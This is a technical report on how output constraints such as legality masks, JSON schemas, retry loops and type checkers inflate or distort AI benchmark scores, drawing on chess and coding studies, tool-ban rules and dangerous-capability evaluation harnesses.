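Allowing repeated attempts raises the score from random guessing much further. Many tests report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right. With four options, random guessing reaches 68% after four attempts and 94% after ten. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) warns that resampling can make such scores look strong even when the model's reasoning hasn't improved.

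### Who could have written the limit

An evaluator can judge whether a limit gives away too much by asking whether someone who has read the task but doesn't know the answer could have written the limit. The AIME range passes because it is a rule of the competition. The four-letter limit also passes, because anyone can count the names. A range of 0 to 336 fails if the evaluator chose 336 because it is the largest number in the answer key. A list of permitted answers compiled from the key also fails. On a test with 200 different answers, it would turn every open question into a multiple-choice question with 200 options.

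Failing this test can greatly change a score. In *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI's Codex translated English requests into small formal languages. Enforcing the language's full grammar raised accuracy from 81.5% to 81.8% on the GeoQuery requests and from 46.4% to 49.2% on the SMCalFlow requests. A grammar derived from each correct answer raised it to 96.8% and 83.6%. Most of that gain came from showing Codex the derived grammar in the prompt, which gave 96.1% and 80.0% without enforcing the grammar on the output. Evaluators should therefore check both the prompt and the schema for leaked answers.

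Revealing even one token of the answer can help a model substantially. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer, such as the "P" of "Paris". Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English trivia questions whose answers had two or more tokens. In tests on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy.

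Sok and colleagues also tested whether the correct token only added information or also drew out knowledge already in the model. They compared each correct opening with a wrong one of the same kind and similar probability, such as "L" for London. The four models in this test continued the correct opening more confidently than the wrong one on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. Some of the knowledge was therefore already in the models. But only someone with the answer key could have supplied the correct token, so the higher score doesn't measure a model's unaided performance.

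A limit written from the question alone can still do some of the model's work, because whoever writes it may be able to solve part of the task. In the last-letter puzzle, for example, a schema could require the answer to begin with the last letter of the first of the four names, which would do a quarter of the task. A limit must therefore not do any of the work that the test is meant to measure. Counting the four names for the model is harmless in a test of spelling, but it would spoil a test of counting. A program that calculates a new limit at every step, as for the legal moves in chess, can do much more of the work.

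## Legality masks in games and code

In a 2025 chess contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts AI competitions, 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were due to illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Flash write a program that checks each move before it reaches the board. With that program, Flash won more often than it lost against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model. Flash had not changed, so the improvement came from the program.

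### A checker that the model wrote

The program has one function that proposes a move and another, `is_legal_action`, that checks whether a move is legal. To develop it, researchers at Google DeepMind ran the code in ten copies of a game at once, for up to 1,000 steps or until it broke a rule. They sent up to five of the failures, with error messages, back to Flash, which rewrote the code. A search procedure kept several versions and chose which one to improve next. Development took an average of 14.5 rounds per game, though chess took 64.

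During play, Flash generates a move, which the checker tests. If the checker rejects it, the harness prompts Flash again with a warning that the move was illegal. This is a retry loop rather than a mask, but like a legality mask it relies on a program that encodes the rules. Lou and colleagues also describe a variant closer to a mask, in which the code lists the legal moves and the model only ranks them.

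They trained legality checkers for 145 games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games such as chess, blackjack and Sudoku. They deleted the hints about available moves from some of these games so that the code could not copy them. In fresh test runs, every checker reached 100% legal moves. They used 32 of the games to test whether Flash also played better.

In the 16 two-player games, Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Pro had no checker, so the result doesn't show which model is the better player. In the 16 one-player games, Flash averaged 0.673 alone and 0.745 with the checker, while Pro averaged 0.707 alone. The checker added 0.072, about twice the gap between the two models without it, so whichever model had received it would probably have come out ahead. Lou and colleagues could have tested this by giving Pro the same checker,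 since the finished code works with any model.

In the extreme variant, Flash wrote the whole strategy as a Python program, and no model took part in play. This time the feedback included the game's reward as well as its rulings on legality, and training took 89 rounds on average. The programs averaged 0.870 on the one-player games, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Game by game, however, GPT-5.2 won five, the programs won three, and they tied on eight, so the programs' higher average came from larger margins in fewer games. The programs had also gone through many rounds of practice in each game, and GPT-5.2 had none. The 0.870 is a measure of how well Flash can program with that much feedback, and says little about how well it would choose a move itself. (Whether a no-tools rule would allow such a program is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

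### How much illegal moves hide

A high rate of illegal moves can hide either good or poor play. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) has examples of both. In the study, 44 models each played 30 games against an opponent that picked its moves at random. Before each move, a model could request the board or a list of legal moves. It forfeited the game if it gave three invalid responses in a row or used ten turns of conversation without moving.

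| Share of games | Models without reasoning training | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeited through instruction errors | 71.9% | 24.4% |
| Lost by checkmate | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Drawn | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Won | 0.7% | 45.4% |

On the benchmark's main score, which counts a draw as half a win, the models without reasoning training averaged about 13%. If a mask had turned every forfeit into a draw, their average would have risen to about 49% with no extra wins. A random player would score about the same, 50%, against another random player, because the two are evenly matched.

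Two real models show that this outcome is plausible. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Max, the best of the models without reasoning training, followed the rules well enough never to forfeit, but neither outscored an opponent that moved at random. They drew 90% and 97% of their games, most of which ran to the limit of 100 moves per side, and both scored about 48%.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the opposite problem. It forfeited 60% of its games, but won 58% of those it finished and never lost one by checkmate. The forfeits probably concealed real ability, and a mask might have revealed it. An evaluator who saw only the forfeit rate could not have told which kind of model they had.

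The rate of illegal moves also depends on the positions in the test. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for one move in each of 1,500 positions. A third were well-known openings, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces placed at random. At their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6% of these positions, respectively, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. A legality mask would therefore have almost no effect on either model's results in a test of well-known openings, but a very large effect in a test of randomly placed pieces.

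Some of these "illegal moves" were format errors. Pleiss and colleagues counted an answer as illegal if their software could not read it as a move, which happened with 14.4% of Claude's answers. Claude's overall illegal-move rate was about 30%, so nearly half of its illegal moves may have been notation errors. A format constraint that accepts any well-formed move, legal or not, would have removed those errors without giving the model any information about the position.

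### Showing the model the legal moves

Many tests list the legal moves in the prompt instead of enforcing them. Kolasani and colleagues tested two reasoning models at low effort with and without this list, again with 30 games per setting against the random player.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| List available on request (standard) | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| No list | 36.7% | 86.7% |
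| List always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| List and board always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |

Grok 3 Mini lost 25 points without the list, so it apparently relied on it. o4-mini improved when the list was removed, but improved more when the list was always there. One explanation is that o4-mini knew the rules well enough but had trouble with the extra step of requesting the list. It improved similarly, to 95.0%, when it received the board in FEN, a standard one-line code for chess positions. Each setting had only 30 games, so a 13-point difference is equivalent to four games. Still, the results suggest that o4-mini's standard score measured its handling of the interface as much as its chess.

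Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, looked at the quality of individual moves. They gave models 1,000 positions, with and without a list of legal moves, and counted how often each model chose one of the three best moves according to Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. These are some of their results, from runs in which the models could reason before answering:

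| Model | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, no list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 89.8% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| Random player | – | 100% | – | 14.8% |

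With the list, Qwen3-8B found a top move six times as often as without it, but a player choosing randomly from the list did slightly better. Random choice would have produced the whole improvement, so the increase isn't evidence of better chess ability.

The three strongest models in the table chose slightly fewer top moves with the list, even though they made fewer illegal ones. Liu and colleagues noticed that a list can lead a model to do less analysis. In one position, Black had just captured a pawn and White had 37 legal moves. With the list, Qwen3-235B advanced a pawn without any analysis. Without it, the model compared five candidate moves and developed a bishop, which Liu and colleagues consider the better move.

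The example is weaker than it looks, because the usual reply is to recapture the pawn and Qwen3-235B did not do so either time. Contrary to the example, the model did better on average with the list, finding a top move in 24.9% of positions with it and 17.0% without. The list seems to prevent illegal moves but also to discourage analysis. A model that makes many illegal moves gains more from the list than it loses, while a model like o3, which rarely makes them, has little to gain. A mask on the final move can't discourage analysis in this way, because the model reasons without seeing the list.

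Over whole games, the list of legal moves helped even GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues had models play one another and rated them on a scale like the one used for human players. The list raised GPT-4.1's rating from 1623 to 1686 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1616 to 1819. Preventing illegal moves helps more over a full game than in isolated positions because a single failure can forfeit the game. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1482 to 1553 with the list, while a random player was rated 1524. The margin of error was about 100 points either way, so neither DeepSeek-V3 rating clearly differs from random play.

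### Different rules for different models

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, which compared how language models played against Stockfish on a weak setting. Most played badly, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, played surprisingly well, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024).

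For the open models, Dynomight generated the legal moves for each position and used a grammar to enforce them. OpenAI's interface did not accept full grammars, so its models got up to ten tries to produce a legal move. If all ten failed, Dynomight picked a legal move at random. A Hackaday commenter who quoted this method objected that limiting a model to legal moves isn't a fair test of its playing strength.

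Ten tries are enough for most models to produce a legal move. If a model's tries are independent and half are illegal, all ten will fail about once in 1,000 moves. If nine in ten are illegal, all ten will fail on 35% of moves, and the random picker will choose those moves instead. They would count towards the model's result, which might overstate the ability of a model that would otherwise have forfeited.

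The mask may have put the open models at a disadvantage, because masks and retries can lead a model to different valid answers. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to Nxe5, an illegal knight capture, 28% to d4, a sensible pawn move, and 2% to Na3, a poor move but the only legal knight move. If both knight moves begin with the token `N`, the mask allows that token and then forces `a3`, so the model plays Na3 72% of the time. If the model instead retried after each illegal move, it would play d4 93% of the time.

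An evaluator can avoid this distortion by computing the model's probability for each complete legal move, then sampling a move in proportion to those probabilities. A chess position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, so this is practical for any model whose token probabilities are available.

Dynomight's main finding holds despite the unequal treatment, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also outplayed other OpenAI models that had the same ten tries. The comparison between open and closed models is much less reliable. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that Dynomight later attributed the surprising result mainly to the difference between models that continue a text and models that reply in a chat. GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when it was given a few worked examples and told to repeat all the earlier moves before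 choosing the next.

Later tests have treated illegal moves in other ways. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the legal moves in the prompt, allows ten retries and then declares the game lost. Liu and colleagues allow five retries before a forfeit. Pleiss and colleagues allow none and score an illegal move as badly as a move that allows checkmate. A model with a moderate rate of illegal moves could score well on one of these tests and badly on another, so scores from different chess tests are comparable only if the rule for illegal moves is the same.

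### Legal code

Compilers reject invalid programs much as a chess arbiter rejects illegal moves. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a legality mask for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks data types before a program runs. Suppose a function must return text, and the variable `total` holds a number. Once the model has written `return total`, the mask blocks the semicolon because the function would then return a number. It allows a full stop because the model could continue with `total.toString()`, which converts the number to text. The software has to recompute the mask as the program grows, since each new variable changes what the model may legally write next.

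On two standard sets of short programming problems, this mask removed more than half of the compile errors. A mask that enforced only TypeScript's grammar removed less than a tenth of them, because the models rarely got brackets or keywords wrong. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. A model that solved 60% of the problems would solve 62% or 63% with the mask. Most programs already compiled without the mask, and many of those that compiled only because of it still failed their tests.

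The mask helped more on repairing programs that did not compile, raising the number of correct repairs by 37%. Every problem in that test began with the kind of error the mask prevents. An evaluator could therefore make the same mask look minor or impressive by choosing the task.

A type checker also supplies more information than a JSON grammar does, including which functions exist and what kind of data each one accepts. If a model tries to call a nonexistent function, the mask steers it towards a real one. This is reasonable in a test of practical programming, since professional programmers get similar help from their editors, but in a test of how well a model recalls a programming library, the mask would supply part of the answer.

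Coding agents more often get this help from a check on each edit after the model writes it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix 300 real bugs in Python projects. Their harness gave the model an edit command that rejected any change that introduced a syntax error, showed the model the error and let it try again.

| Editing set-up | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Edit command with syntax check | 18.0% |
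| Edit command without the check | 15.0% |
| No edit command, ordinary shell commands only | 10.3% |

The syntax check helped the model fix nine more bugs out of 300, and the edit command added another 14. Together they nearly doubled the number of bugs the model fixed compared with using the shell alone. The check catches a mistake before the model builds on it, though it never suggests a correction. Two laboratories could report quite different scores for the same model because their harnesses handle edits differently, even if neither uses constrained decoding.

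### Controls for a fair comparison

Suppose an evaluator tests two models at chess against a random opponent, with a draw counting as half a win, and gets these results:

| Player | Without a mask | With a legality mask |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 52% |
| Model B | 45% | 70% |
| Random player | – | 50% |

Model A gains more from the mask than Model B, but it only matches the random player, so the evaluator has no evidence that it can play chess. Model B scores 20 points above the random player. If the evaluator had used the mask only for Model A, as Lou and colleagues used the checker only for Flash, Model A would have appeared to be the better player, 52% to 45%.

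Giving every model the same mask used to be difficult because some providers did not accept grammars. An evaluator can now list the legal moves in a schema as the permitted values of a field, and the main providers can enforce that list. Claude may not keep the capitalisation of the listed values, however, and in standard chess notation "bxc3" is a pawn capture while "Bxc3" is a bishop capture. Coordinates such as "b2c3" avoid this problem. If one of the models can't run under a mask, it is fairest to give them all the same retry loop, with the same number of tries and the same final penalty.

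The order of the legal moves doesn't affect a mask, but if the moves also appear in the prompt, the evaluator should shuffle them. A Hackaday reader pointed out that a chess engine may list moves from best to worst, in which case a model that tends to pick from the top of a list will seem to play well.

The random player must choose from the same legal moves as the models, in the same positions. Its results then show how much the mask helps, which can vary a great deal within one game. When a king is in check, for example, the mask allows only moves that end the check, and if there is just one, the mask supplies the entire answer. The random player gets the same help, so the difference between its result and the model's reflects what the model added. The control also takes very little compute, since it needs no calls to a model.

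Legality and move quality need separate figures because a combined score can hide either one. Pleiss and colleagues measured quality in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) lost per move compared with the best available move, and scored an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. On that combined measure, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was worse than a random player everywhere except in well-known openings. When they excluded illegal moves, GPT-5 lost only 26 centipawns per move in the well-known openings, about a quarter of what the random player lost. In positions with scattered pieces, its legal moves were no better than random ones. A legality mask would probably have raised GPT-5 only to the level of random play in those positions.

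Leaving out illegal moves also introduces a bias, because the remaining positions are those where the model found a legal move, and they may be easier than the rest. Pleiss and colleagues compared the model's result on these positions with the random player's result on all positions. An evaluator can remove the mismatch by scoring the random player only on the positions that the model answered legally, or by running the model again under a mask so that every position has a legal answer.

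It also helps to choose a task on which random legal play scores close to zero, because knowing the legal moves is then of little use without the ability to choose between them. Liu and colleagues included puzzles that require the solver to find every move of a fixed sequence. Their random player, which always moved legally, solved 0.7% of these puzzles, while GPT-4.1 solved 7.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.0% and o3 55.6%.

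## Deciding whether a constraint breaks a no-tools rule

A no-tools rule forbids a model outside help, such as a search engine, a calculator or a chess engine, so that the score reflects what the model can do by itself. A legality mask is also outside help, because a program outside the model works out which moves are legal. But the model never calls that program, so the logs of a no-tools test will contain no tool calls even if the evaluator applied a legality mask.

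### The wording of current bans

The FACTS benchmark suite from Google DeepMind shows why a benchmark might ban tools. One of its four parts tests whether a model can answer factual questions "without the aid of external tools", and another tests how well it answers them with search. If the suite gave only one combined score, a model that knows little but searches well could score the same as one that knows the answers.

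Developers often report both kinds of score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, introduced the exam because models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Tools allowed |
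|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Web search, page fetching, code execution, tool calls from code |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | Not detailed |

The Claude figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results and describes the no-tools run as "reasoning only". The run with tools also condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens, which let the model work through up to 3 million tokens. The 7.9-point gap may therefore come partly from the harness as well as from the tools. The DeepSeek figures come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a catalogue of published scores, which notes that DeepSeek's model card doesn't detail the tool set.

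None of these descriptions mentions output constraints. The organisers of Kaggle's 2025 chess contest had a more specific rule for matches by text input, which Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes as "no tools, no move validation". A legality mask would clearly break that rule. Under "reasoning only" or "no tools", the evaluator has to decide whether a mask is allowed.

### Ranking constraints by what they compute

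The more a program computes about the particular task, the closer it comes to being a tool.

| Constraint | What the program computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Nothing about the task | A JSON object with one answer field |
| Fixed answer range | Nothing during the run, since the limit comes from the question or the test's rules | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
| Rule checker | The options that the rules allow in the current state | The legal moves in a chess position |
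| Compiler or type checker | Whether the unfinished program can still become a valid one | The functions that accept a given variable |
| Action picker | The action itself | A chess engine |

A type checker ranks above a chess rule checker because it needs knowledge, such as which functions a library contains, as well as rules. But it won't always help more, since a model that programs well but plays chess badly may gain little from a type checker and a lot from a list of legal moves.

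Code that checks whether moves are legal can also influence which move is chosen. In the variant that Lou and colleagues describe, code lists moves for the model to rank. This code is only a rule checker if it lists every legal move. If it leaves out legal moves that it rates as poor, it makes part of the choice for the model. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the code's list with the full list of legal moves from a standard chess library.

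Most tool bans exclude code execution, whoever wrote the code, just as an exam that bans calculators also bans one the student built. Running the checking and game-playing programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote would therefore break most such bans, although one could argue that the programs are only the model's own knowledge written down.

Following ordinary engineering advice can move a harness up this ranking. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to "Offload the burden from the model and use code where possible." For instance, if the software already has a customer's order number, the model shouldn't have to supply it to the refund function. When a test harness fills in arguments this way, the model can no longer get them wrong.

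### Measuring the information in a mask

The ranking depends only on the program, but how much a mask helps also depends on the model. One way to estimate the help is to ask how much the mask tells the model that it had not already worked out. If Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens, the mask supplies

information = −log₂ Z bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If the model gave the allowed tokens a total probability of 0.98, the mask supplies 0.03 bits. If it gave them 0.08, the mask supplies 3.6 bits, about as much as picking one of 12 equally likely options. This quantity is the same as Reddy and colleagues' projection tax, but using it to measure outside help is original to this report.

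The bits that a legality mask supplies add up over a run. At 0.03 bits per move, the total over 40 moves is about 1.2 bits, which corresponds to the 45% of games that the hypothetical chess player finished without an illegal move. The amount also depends on the test. Based on the illegal-move rates that Pleiss and colleagues found, the same mask would give Gemini 3 Flash almost nothing in well-known openings but about 1 bit per move with randomly placed pieces.

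The measure can badly understate how much a constraint helps because it ignores what the blocked tokens would have done. Suppose an agent is repairing a database and gives a 20% probability to a command that would erase it. A mask that blocks the command supplies only 0.32 bits, but if the agent's output is sampled, the mask prevents the erasure in one run out of five.

The number of bits a mask supplies can overstate how much it helps with the task. If a model gives 92% of its probability to a friendly opening sentence and the other 8% to JSON, a mask that forces JSON supplies 3.6 bits, none of which concern the task. An evaluator can remove this effect by comparing the mask with one that enforces only the format. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to well-formed chess moves, legal or not, and 4% to legal ones. Enforcing the format supplies 1 bit, and enforcing legality supplies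 another 3.6, because legal moves have 8% of the probability given to well-formed ones.

When a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the evaluator can estimate the probability of a legal answer by asking the model for the same move 50 times without a mask and counting the legal answers. Four legal answers give an estimate of 0.08. If there are none, the true probability is likely below 0.06, so the mask supplies at least about 4 bits.

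Because of these weaknesses, a low number of bits isn't enough to show that a mask complies with a no-tools rule. Evaluators can better judge how much the program contributed by measuring how much the mask changes the model's score and comparing that with how much it changes a random player's score.

### A tool, or part of the interface?

On a strict view, any program that reads the current state of the task is a tool. The best argument for this view comes from the chess benchmark of Kolasani and colleagues, where `get_legal_moves` is a tool the model can call. They call access to it "a major advantage", and it was one for Grok 3 Mini. A legality mask computes the same list of legal moves and applies it without a call from the model. If a ban covers the call but not the mask, an evaluator can get round the ban by moving the program to another part of the harness. Lou and colleagues similarly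 describe their own method as "offloading" the legality check from the model to an external program.

The opposing view is that the rules of a task are part of its interface. A chess player at a physical board doesn't have to remember where the pieces are, and nobody regards the board as outside help. Chess websites also block illegal moves, yet their users are still playing unaided. By this argument, a model that has to track the position from text and write flawless notation has a disadvantage unrelated to choosing good moves, and the mask only removes that disadvantage.

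A physical chess board displays the position, but it doesn't stop a player from moving a bishop like a knight. Comparing a constraint to a board therefore justifies showing the model the position, but not masking illegal moves. A website that refuses illegal moves is a closer match to a mask, but the player still has to think of another move, so it resembles a retry loop more than a token mask.

Knowing which moves are legal is also part of the skill. The rules from FIDE, the international chess federation, define the aim of the game as attacking the king so that the opponent "has no legal move", so a player who can't tell which moves are legal can't recognise checkmate. Treating a legal-move mask as part of the interface is reasonable for a contest about strategy if every player gets the same mask, but not for a test of whether a model understands chess.

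The interface view is harder to apply to typed programs. A programming language's rules cover its brackets and keywords, but a type checker also steers the model towards functions that exist, much as searching the documentation would. The strict view gives a clearer answer, and it matches what readers would expect of a no-tools coding score.

**A JSON answer** is a problem for the strict view because a JSON grammar also keeps track of open brackets, yet hardly anyone would call it a tool. The strict view therefore has to separate the state of the text from the state of the task, but when the answer is a program, the two are the same. Bracket tracking is not a problem for the interface view. But a JSON schema can also include a legality mask, and a list of legal moves is as informative in JSON as in any other format.

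Neither view works for all three cases, so the decision should depend on what the test is meant to measure. If that is unclear, the strict view is the safer default. Mistaking a harmless mask for a tool only means an extra run or a few more words in a label, but mistaking a tool for a harmless mask leads readers to credit the model with the program's work.

### Masks that enforce a ban

A mask can also make a model comply with a tool ban. If the software blocks the marker that opens a tool call, the model can't make one. This doesn't break the ban, since it tells the model nothing about the task. (The information measure would still register 1.3 bits if the model had given the marker a 60% probability, which is another reason not to rely on it alone.)

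But blocking the marker doesn't remove the tools from the prompt. OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a request that includes tools gets a system prompt beginning "In this environment you have access to a set of tools". A model that gets such a prompt but can't call tools may plan around a calculator it can't use, and score lower than if the prompt hadn't mentioned one.

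Providers differ in how clearly they say whether their "none" setting removes tool definitions from the prompt. Google's *Function calling* equates the setting with sending no function declarations. OpenAI describes its version as a way to "imitate the behavior of passing no functions", and Anthropic says only that its version prevents Claude from using tools. Neither explains whether the definitions stay in the prompt. The surest way to keep them out is to omit the tool list from the request.

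The evaluator should also look for tools that the setting may not cover. Google's modes apply to functions that the developer declares, while its built-in search and code execution are separate entries in the request. In some products, the evaluator can't turn the tools off. When Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* tested Google's model, it was available only through the Gemini app, where it could run code and search the web internally. A score obtained this way can't count as a no-tools score, even if the evaluator never asks the model to use a tool.

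Some evaluators may want to allow tools during research and withdraw them for the final answer. With Claude Fable 5.2, however, changing the tool list mid-conversation and then sending back the model's earlier thinking causes an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The harness can avoid the error by dropping the earlier thinking, but then the model has to answer without it.

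### Tool settings and reasoning

The three companies use different names for similar settings.

| What the model may do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide for itself (default when the request includes tools) | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` |
| Must call at least one tool | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
| Must call a named tool | The function's name | `tool` and a name | `ANY` with one permitted name |
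| Call no tools | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

OpenAI also has an `allowed_tools` setting, which limits the model to some of the tools listed in the request without changing the list. Google is previewing a `VALIDATED` mode, in which the model may reply in text or call a function, but any call must fit the schema.

Forcing a tool call can raise a score by making a model use a calculator when it would otherwise have guessed, or lower it by removing the model's reasoning. Every Claude model that accepts forced calls starts its reply with the call, without thinking first. Anthropic says that forcing a call should not reduce performance, but it says this after describing the missing explanatory text, so it isn't safe to assume the same for hard problems that need long reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 always thinks and rejects forced calls, as do several other recent Claude models. Anthropic suggests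 using `auto` and naming the tool in the prompt instead.

*Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), an Anthropic tutorial since updated for Claude Haiku 5.5, includes an example with two tools, a calculator and `print_sentiment_scores`. The prompt was a tweet by someone who had four cats and adopted two more. With tool choice set to `auto`, Haiku noted in its thinking that the sum was simple enough to answer directly, then called the calculator anyway. When Albert forced the sentiment tool, Haiku produced the scores without thinking and also called the calculator. Forcing one tool therefore doesn't ban the others, and developers have to turn off parallel calls separately.

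The sentiment "tool" in this example computes nothing and only receives the scores that Haiku produces. Many harnesses collect final answers through a similar `submit_answer` tool, which doesn't break a tool ban because it returns nothing that could help the model. But if the harness forces the call on a Claude model that allows forced calls, the model answers without thinking, and its score may fall for the same reason as with an answer-only schema.

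OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface may create a similar problem. An example in OpenAI's *Function calling* sets the reasoning effort to "none" when it gives GPT-5.6 Terra a tool. APIYI, a company that resells model access, mentions in its own *Function calling* guide that combining tools with reasoning effort is restricted from GPT-5.4 onwards, and gives this as a reason to move to the newer Responses interface. An evaluator using Chat Completions should therefore check whether the model was reasoning in the run with tools.

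Differences in reasoning can reverse the apparent effect of a tool. Suppose a model scores 70% with thinking and no tools, 50% without thinking or tools, and 65% when a forced calculator call replaces its thinking. An evaluator who compared only the 70% and 65% runs would conclude that the calculator lowered the score, although it added 15 points when the model wasn't thinking. To measure the calculator's effect, the evaluator needs to use the same reasoning setting in both runs or add a third run without thinking or tools.

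Even `auto` can raise or lower the result. Google reports that thinking makes its models better at deciding when to call a function, and Albert warns that Claude can call tools too readily. A model that makes a needless call may waste one of a limited number of turns, and one that calls tools too rarely may get a sum wrong when a calculator was available.

### A decision procedure

1. **Read the ban's wording.** If it mentions move validation, output constraints or permitted checkers, follow it. Otherwise, write down what the test is meant to measure before looking at any scores.
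2. **List every program that affects the answer.** Include masks, schemas that change from turn to turn, retry checks and code that fills in arguments, whether or not the interface calls them tools.
3. **Allow fixed formats and ranges** that someone could write from the question or the test's rules, without knowing the answer or doing any of the work that the test measures.
4. **For a program that reads the task's state or analyses the model's code, imagine that the model had to call it.** If the ban would forbid the call, the mask breaks the ban too. The exception is a checker that the test's rules make part of the interface, in which case every model and the random player must get the same one.
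5. **Reject any program that picks the action** or removes legal options because they are poor.
6. **If the answer is still unclear, run the test with and without the mask.** Give the unmasked result as the no-tools score and label the other by what it adds, for example "no tools, with legality mask".
7. **Check that the ban itself worked.** The requests should contain no tools except a form for submitting the answer, the raw responses should contain no other calls, and the model should have had the same chance to reason as in the run with tools.

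## Output constraints in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm on its own or help someone else cause it. The main subjects are cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and autonomous work.

Most cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model works inside an isolated computer system and must get past its defences to find a hidden string, the flag. Biology and chemistry tests range from multiple-choice questions to writing laboratory protocols, a task on which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares models with PhD-level experts. UK AISI's autonomy tests include simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers.

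| Task | What the model must output | Where a constraint may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Commands, then the flag | Tool-call schema, command parser, retries, submission form |
| Multiple-choice questions | One of the listed options | The list of options, the method of reading the choice |
| Open questions | A number or a short text | Answer schema, the grader's tolerance |
| Research and software tasks | Files and a final submission | File-format checks, rules about when the model may submit |

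In cyber tests, the flag is usually a random string, so constraining its format barely helps a model guess it. Formatting matters mostly for the commands the model uses to find the flag.

### Formatting faults in the test of o1

In December 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes published results from their joint test of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. They reported that the early version they received had several problems with calling tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

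At each step of a loop, the harness sent the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. It then parsed the model's reply into a command, ran it in a sandbox and added the result to the record. In the US cyber test, each attempt ended after 100 messages, with one tool call per message, so a malformed call would normally have used up one of the model's 100 chances to act.

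Staff first ran the tests on a separate set of development tasks and read the results for signs of such faults. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran the full tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development tasks, made more repairs and ran the full tests again. These are some of the final results:

| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
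|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 public cyber tasks, solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level, solved at least once in ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK software engineering tasks, average success per attempt | 50% | 67% |

All the published results come from runs with the repairs in place, so they don't show how much the faults had cost. The institutes also warn that a version of o1 better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests. A reader therefore can't tell whether o1 trailed on the UK tasks because it was less capable or because some faults were left. (The gap in the cyber row was also within the margin of error.)

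Other parts of the same test used output rules unrelated to decoding. In a set of machine-learning tasks, an agent that never submitted anything scored 0%, so US AISI added scripts the agent could use to check the format of its work. The submission tool also returned an error until the agent had used at least 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool time. That rule prevented an agent from submitting its first attempt and stopping there, and it may have raised scores more than any formatting fix did.

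US AISI reviewed the logs from the biology tests and found that agents often failed to escape their inputs properly. Escaping means marking characters such as quotation marks so that a program doesn't misread them. A JSON mask prevents only one form of this error, because it guarantees that the string holding the model's Python code is valid JSON but doesn't check the Python itself.

### One model, two command formats

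*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) ran 14 models on 15 capture-the-flag challenges and quantified how much the command format can matter. The models replied in free text, and the harness extracted each command from XML tags, a Markdown code block or JSON, depending on the set-up.

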